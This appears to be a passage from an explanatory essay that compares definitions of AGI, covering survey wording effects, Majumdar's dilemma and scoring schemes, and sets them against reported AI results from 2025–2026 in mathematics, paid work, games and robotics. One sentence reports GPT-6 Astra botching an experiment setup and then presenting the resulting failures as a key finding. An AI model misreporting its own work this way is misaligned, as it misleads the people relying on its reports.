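AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

The generalised mean with exponent p is the ordinary average when p = 1, and lower values of p penalise weaknesses more. Suppose a system scores 1, the maximum, on nine abilities and 0.1 on the tenth. Its overall score is 91 per cent with p = 1, about 79 per cent as p approaches 0, and about 53 per cent with p = −1. If it scored zero on the tenth ability, its overall score would be zero in the last two cases.

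Which systems count as AGI depends on the choice of abilities and on how well a system must do to get full marks. The weights and the type of average don't affect this, because a system reaches 100 per cent only with full marks for every ability. They do affect how close an imperfect system seems to be.

The list of abilities is open to objection because it comes from tests of humans. Factor analysis can find only abilities in which people differ, so it misses anything that all healthy adults do about equally well. Moravec's paradox suggests that these abilities may be the hardest for machines. The list may also include too much, since a deaf professor would lose at least ten points and nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

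Definitions also differ on whether a system may use aids. Many systems make up for poor long-term memory by rereading a long record of earlier work, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide real weaknesses. They have a point about efficiency and reliability, since a record of several weeks' work can become too long to use. But people keep diaries and look things up too. A definition based on results would give credit for a job done with notes, whereas the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose tests the underlying ability.

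*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) approves of the precise human standard but notes that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system could get full marks by answering every question put to it without ever starting or managing work on its own. It would fail under OpenAI's charter because it would not be "highly autonomous".

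### A survey that worked as an experiment on wording

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. It asked them in two different ways when machines would outperform humans at everything (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

One group of 1,714 people was asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A second group, of 774, was asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore anything "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

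The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and at every occupation by 2116.

The second date is 69 years later than the first, which is strange. An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too, and the second date should be no later than the first.

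The survey assigned people to questions at random, as Grace explains in *FAQ*, so the two groups are unlikely to have held very different views beforehand. About 15 per cent of invited researchers took part, so the dates may not represent the whole field, but that would not explain a gap between two random groups.

Grace and colleagues calculated the dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, so the dates are not medians. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers and found the same gap between tasks and occupations. People asked when the chance would reach 50 per cent gave a median answer of 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. Others, asked for the chance within 20 years, gave a median answer of 30 per cent for tasks and 2 per cent for occupations.

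This second difference in wording also changed the answers, even though the definition was the same for both groups. When the question was about tasks, people who named a date put the 50 per cent point 17 years away on average, and people who estimated chances for given years put it 34 years away.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between tasks and occupations, because the two groups' questions differed in more than the definition. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Only the people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only if they were asked about occupations, or overlooked the instruction about feasibility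 and estimated when employers would replace people.

The explanation about physical work fits poorly with the jobs people named. The largest group, with 91 answers, was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences with 77. If respondents had mainly been thinking of manual work, more of them would probably have named jobs such as electrician. Perhaps thinking about a particular job reminds people of all the small responsibilities that "every task" includes but doesn't bring to mind.

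Other surveys in the series found the gap too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, in which respondents' forecasts were 122 years away for occupations and about 45 years away for tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues still had no explanation for the gap when they published the 2023 results in a journal in 2025. The latest survey took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), its 1,580 respondents gave 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Both dates had moved earlier but were still 56 years apart.

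Adamczewski finds that the earlier date, from the question about tasks, gets far more publicity, and recommends combining the two questions. Doing so gives 2073 for the 2023 survey. But a combined date has no clear meaning if the two groups were imagining different events. It seems better to quote both dates, each with the wording of its question.

### Majumdar's dilemma

In January 2026 the computer scientist Angshul Majumdar argued that some popular definitions don't define anything. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, presents a dilemma for anyone who defines AGI as the ability to solve any problem:

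1. If the range of problems is unrestricted, it includes undecidable ones such as the halting problem. No algorithm can solve these, so AGI is impossible.
2. If we restrict the range until a system can solve everything in it, the restriction does all the work. "Universal problem solver" is then a grand name for competence in a limited field, and the definition is "conceptually empty".

No machine can solve the halting problem, so no machine can meet a definition of general capability that requires solving "any problem". This doesn't affect definitions that refer to what humans can do, because nobody has shown that humans can solve the halting problem either.

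The second half is much weaker. Suppose a bridge can carry any lorry of up to 40 tonnes. Its ability is restricted, and we learn most of what we want to know from that limit. It is still informative to say that the bridge can carry these lorries, because many bridges would collapse under a 40-tonne load.

Now take the claim that one system can do all paid remote work. To make it definite, let the work be everything people were paid to do from home in 2025, let the standard be the median worker in each job, and let the system cost no more than that worker. The claim covers translators, accountants, programmers and therapists, so it is demanding. It is also open to test. An investigator could draw 300 assignments at random from real jobs, give each to the system and to a human, and ask employers to judge the results without knowing which was which. If the system fell short on 1 per cent of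 such work or more, the chance of its passing all 300 would be at most

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A perfect result would therefore be good evidence that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a restricted definition that is even harder to meet. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a running cost of no more than five times that of the human labour. The institute's panel evidently didn't consider this definition empty, since in spring 2026 its median expert thought it 80 per cent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050.

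Majumdar's objection is partly right, because the timing of the restriction matters. People chose what to pay for in 2025 without asking which tasks would suit a particular machine. But if a machine's defenders remove each task from the list after the machine fails at it, the machine will eventually pass and the claim becomes trivial.

Majumdar's own framework allows restricted claims. Under it, a statement about AGI is meaningful once somebody specifies a family of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time, memory and data. Performance can then be summarised as the average score, or as the highest score that the system reaches on all but a small share δ of tasks. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on every task, while another scores 1 on nine-tenths of them and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.9, but on the second measure, with δ = 0.05, the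 first system still gets 0.9 and the second gets 0.

Majumdar also proves that a system can lose its AGI status after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks, but this can happen with any pass mark. If marks run from 0 to 1, replacing 1 per cent of the tasks can lower an average by at most 0.01, so only a system that was barely passing could lose its status. Majumdar further proves that no program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is AGI. This rules out a perfect general method of certification, but one system can still be tested on a sample of tasks.

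Majumdar also considers the term "human-level" undefined, because people differ so much and there is no agreed list of tasks. This is a fair criticism of the phrase on its own, but the Forecasting Research Institute addresses it by specifying a percentile, a year and a set of occupations.

### One imaginary system, seven verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system that can do the non-physical work in any existing occupation better than 90 per cent of the professionals in it, at half their cost. Given a job description, it works for weeks without supervision. It has no body. It stores no new memories and relies on written notes, which it rereads each morning. If a new occupation appears, or somebody invents a new board game, the company has to retrain it for six months on millions of examples. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it full marks for nine of their ten abilities, all except memory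 storage.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Passes | It beats the 90th percentile at non-physical work and is cheap enough |
| Morris and colleagues | Passes at "Expert" level, if the tasks are existing work | It is broad and reaches the 90th percentile |
| OpenAI's charter | Depends | Non-physical work may or may not be "most" of the valuable work |
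| Hassabis | Probably fails | People can learn a new board game in an evening |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Fails, with 90 per cent | It cannot store long-term memories |
| Grace and colleagues, every task | Fails | It cannot lift a patient or wire a house |
| Chollet | Scores badly | It needs millions of examples to gain a skill |

Morris and colleagues would probably rate the system lower, because they recommend including the ability to learn new skills among the tasks. A working long-term memory would raise its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition to 100 per cent, even if it did exactly the same work as before. A robot body would help it meet the survey's definition but make no difference under Chollet's.

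OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can also make billions. Profit also depends on competition, so the imaginary system might qualify as AGI while one company sold it and stop qualifying once three companies sold identical copies and cut their prices.

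## How the machines of late 2026 fare under each definition

Real systems are more uneven than the imaginary one. By December 2026, AI models had proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, yet the best of them still could not plan a small experiment as well as a good researcher. Most tests also cover only a few models, some of them old. An older model's success is still useful evidence, since newer models can usually do the same, but a failure may be out of date within months.

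### Conversation

In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported a test of Turing's three-player game. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a website that pays research participants. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Johnson, writing for the university, reports that interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time.

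Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. A machine has met that threshold by a wide margin, about 25 years later than he expected.

The result depended on the instructions. Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, and without this persona it passed as human only 36 per cent of the time. The game is also fairly easy. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns people's remarks into questions, passed as human in 23 per cent of its games. Five minutes of conversation with an untrained stranger is a much weaker test than the oral examination on a sonnet that Turing imagined.

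### New mathematics

In November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

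Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps, so nobody has to read all 76,000 lines to know that the proof has no gaps. People still have to check that the statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier, and that nobody has added an axiom. Both checks are short compared with reading the proof.

Other results that autumn were checked in the same way. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis included a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In October OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s.

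This is "Superhuman" performance on Morris and colleagues' scale, at least on these problems. It also refutes one of the supposed disabilities on Turing's list, that no machine would ever do anything really new. Because Alpoge contributed to the Riemann proof, it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. But Anthropic and OpenAI separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic reported that one of its models found the core of Anthropic's algorithm with no human input.

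### Paid work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on the work of its own staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment design. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), each model received roughly the background a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

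Graders checked the output against a list of what Epoch AI expects from employees. A model that did everything on the list would score 100 per cent, and Epoch AI could then hand the task over to it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for the next versions. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work.

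A score of 65 per cent may overstate how close a model is to doing the job because, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the model may be meeting the easier requirements. They found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A colleague would have to redo a report with this mistake, once someone had noticed it.

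No model met the standard on any task, but Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. If testers keep removing tasks that machines can do, machines will always fail everything left on the list. The reverse, in which a machine's defenders remove the tasks it fails, would make a claim about AGI trivially true. Hong and colleagues disclose the removal, and one chart task hardly changes the overall result, but the test measures only the part of the work that remains hard.

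Freelance work gives a broader sample. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index from real assignments in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project on average. A model must complete the whole project, and evaluators judge the result against what a client would expect from a professional.

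Ren and colleagues found that the best system in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or six out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 per cent. These models also had better supporting software than the earlier ones, so not all of the improvement is due to the models themselves.

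Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since then, so the true figure is probably higher now. But it would have to more than triple for AI to do most of these projects, and the index contains only work that people can do remotely. On this evidence, no existing system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

### Answers that a program can check

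AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it can also misread its own failed experiment. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

The difference makes sense given how developers train models. If a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, developers can have a model make millions of attempts and reward the good ones. The finished model can use the same check to discard its failures before anybody sees them. Proofs are an ideal case. Experimental designs have no such check, because someone with experience has to judge whether the experiment would answer the question, which is slow and expensive.

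Epoch AI's results fit this explanation, since the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis and worst on tasks that needed broad judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also answers no, based on early evidence from a test of innovation.

Benchmarks may hide the gap because they mostly contain tasks that a program can mark. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this criticism of a well-known chart from the evaluation group METR that measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. Naam cites internal data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the chart predicted.

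The gap can change, however. Fable's average on Epoch AI's tasks, many of which are open-ended, rose by 17 points from one version to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra, so the trend appears to differ between the two companies' models.

### Learning something new

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills. ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests based on his ideas, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win.

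ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it needed about half as many. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines could win the games.

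Astra's score depends heavily on what information it keeps between moves. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent. In the other set-up, OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, and Astra's best score was 99.9 per cent. The amount of reasoning Astra did greatly affected its score in the standard set-up but made almost no difference in the other, where it never scored below 96 per cent.

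Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from memory rather than from an inability to work out the games. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-5, a model from 2025, which scored 57 per cent overall under their definition of AGI but zero for storing long-term memories. They would probably regard OpenAI's software as a way round that weakness.

ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that each game was beaten by at least two people, and that the designers dropped or revised any that were too difficult. This shows that every game can be won by someone, but it does not imply that any one person can win them all, which Astra comes close to doing on its own.

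ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. Chollet's definition also takes past experience into account, and Astra had read far more text before its first game than any person could. It was more efficient than people within the games, but nobody has a good way of comparing its training with a human childhood.

Machines compare less well with the best human players in longer games. In the card-based strategy game *Slay the Spire*, Astra wins 98 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, it wins 17 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20 per cent, while Epoch AI estimates that top human players win 85 per cent.

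Models improved quickly at another game, the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers*. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience in it. Epoch AI finds that leading models from GPT-6 Astra onwards do better than the median human on average and sometimes as well as top players. A model plays eight practice games and two that count, and its score is the better of those two. A high score does not prove that the model learned from the practice, because it may have played well from the start.

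### Work with a body

On 25 November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published a comparison of how well nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model wrote code to move the robot, and separate software kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and were then tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting.

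In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, followed by Fable 5.2 with 57.5. Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, and Astra also played a toy piano without a mistake. But no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and the models placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. In a version of the test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, even though they had been told it was fragile.

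The models had the most trouble with grasping. Every time a model managed to put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. This is a clear example of Moravec's paradox, since a small child can pick up a sock without thinking about it.

The software between a model and its robot can matter as much as the model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra controlled real robot arms and had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it send several commands in one response, it succeeded in all 10 attempts and typically took 4 minutes, while a person takes a few seconds.

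Some models are improving quickly at this kind of work. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 also outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic has shown it directing real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap.

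Tests with simulated robots measure only how well a machine controls a body. A simulated robot can't wash a real shirt, just as Searle's simulated fire can't burn anything. A definition that includes every human task requires real robots that can do nursing and plumbing, and machines are much further from meeting it than from meeting any definition limited to intellectual work.

### The case that language models already have general intelligence

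Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who teach philosophy, computer science and linguistics at the University of California San Diego, argue in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived. According to Johnson, Chen says that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as a combination of breadth and depth, meaning deep competence in many fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. They sort the evidence people normally accept that another person has it into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as winning an olympiad gold medal and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They conclude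 that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and they do not require the third because nobody requires it of people.

They answer several objections by applying the same standard to humans:

- Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. People also have false memories and biased judgement, and nobody concludes that they lack intelligence.
- Language models have no body. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his paralysis did not make him less intelligent.
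- Language models cannot do everything. No person can do everything either, and octopuses control eight arms independently, which humans cannot do.
- Language models are not perfectly reliable or profitable and do not learn instantly. Chen and colleagues reply that these are demands from industry, and that employers do not make them of individual people before calling them intelligent.

The proofs of autumn 2026 strengthen this argument, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably belongs to the third tier, at least in mathematics. The proofs also weaken the "stochastic parrot" objection that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and must fail on truly new problems.

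The same evidence can justify different conclusions about a person and a machine. Psychologists using factor analysis have found that people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. If a student wins an olympiad medal, we can reasonably expect her to notice when faulty equipment has ruined an experiment. GPT-6 Astra beats people at unfamiliar games, but it failed to notice that an equipment fault had ruined an experiment.

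Chen and colleagues can reply that models have now done well in so many fields that hardly any inference is needed. They can also point out that Epoch AI's standard is high, since most adults have general intelligence but could not design its experiments or graphics. If the standard is one ordinary adult and the tasks are intellectual, Chen and colleagues are probably right.

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick sets a higher standard, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lights into a games console. It read the code of the keyboard's software to find out how the keys worked, then wrote six games that ran at the first attempt. When he asked it to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, then read public agendas from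 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers which projects would soon need their products. Mollick says AI has "almost" met his definition, but not fully, because it is still far worse than people at important parts of many tasks. He adds that the definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

The Hawking example shows that general intelligence does not require a working body, which is all Chen and colleagues need. But it does not support the claim that a machine can do everything a human can do, since that includes physical tasks such as loading a washing machine.

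### Whether the tests can be trusted

Landgrebe and Smith, who think AGI is impossible, argue that high benchmark scores are poor evidence for it. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair, on which leading systems scored nearly 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. This suggests contamination, meaning that the answers were in the models' training data. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that is not public, leading models at first scored about 23 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems are also harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference.

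OpenAI's audit also found flaws that made models look worse than they were. Of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, 59.4 per cent had serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

Landgrebe and Smith describe similar problems with other tests. Some models could guess the incorrect options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to do without having seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination. When models mark other models' answers, they favour long ones. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see these problems as cases of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it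 becomes a target.

These are good reasons to distrust a high score on an old public test, but they do not apply to some of the most important results of 2026. The training data could not have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Length and confidence also do not help an argument pass a check in Lean. Contamination cannot explain why models fail most freelance projects, since it makes scores too high.

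ARC-AGI-3 is a less clear case. ARC Prize scored Astra on unpublished games, and a player cannot win an unfamiliar game by recalling an answer. But 25 other games are public, so developers could have trained their models on that style of game. The imitation game has no answers to leak, but it measures how convincing a machine seems to ordinary people in a short exchange, which is close to Landgrebe and Smith's objection to Chatbot Arena.

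Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty benchmarks are not evidence that AGI is impossible. But they predict that machines will fail tests that use new material and resist training, because machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. The Riemann proof already counts against this prediction as stated, since thousands of its lines must have been new. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics and ARC-AGI-3 are closed worlds with fixed rules, where they never expected machines to fail. The relevant evidence would then come from open-ended work, where machines still fall short but their scores are rising.

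### Verdicts

| Definition | Best evidence | Met or not met |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast for the imitation game | Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute games | Met in 2025 |
| Chen and colleagues: the standard for an individual person | Conversation, olympiad-level problems and new theorems | Probably met |
| Mollick: most experts' level at most intellectual computer tasks | Fable 5.2 meets 82 per cent of one employer's requirements | Almost met |
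| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Better than everyone at some mathematics, below professionals at research design | Depends on the tasks and the level |
| Chollet: efficiency at gaining skills | GPT-6 Astra needs fewer actions than the median finisher on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels | No pass mark, but ahead of people in these games |
| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Models still misjudge open-ended research | Not met |
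| Hendrycks and colleagues: all ten abilities of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored 57 per cent | Not met in 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | No model reached one employer's ordinary standard on any task in its test | Not met |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent of freelance projects by July 2026 | Not met |
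| Goldfeder and colleagues: learning to outperform humans at anything important | Top players still win *Slay the Spire* about four times as often at the hardest setting | Not met |
| Grace and colleagues: every task, better and more cheaply | Nine models failed to put any laundry into a simulated washing machine | Not met |
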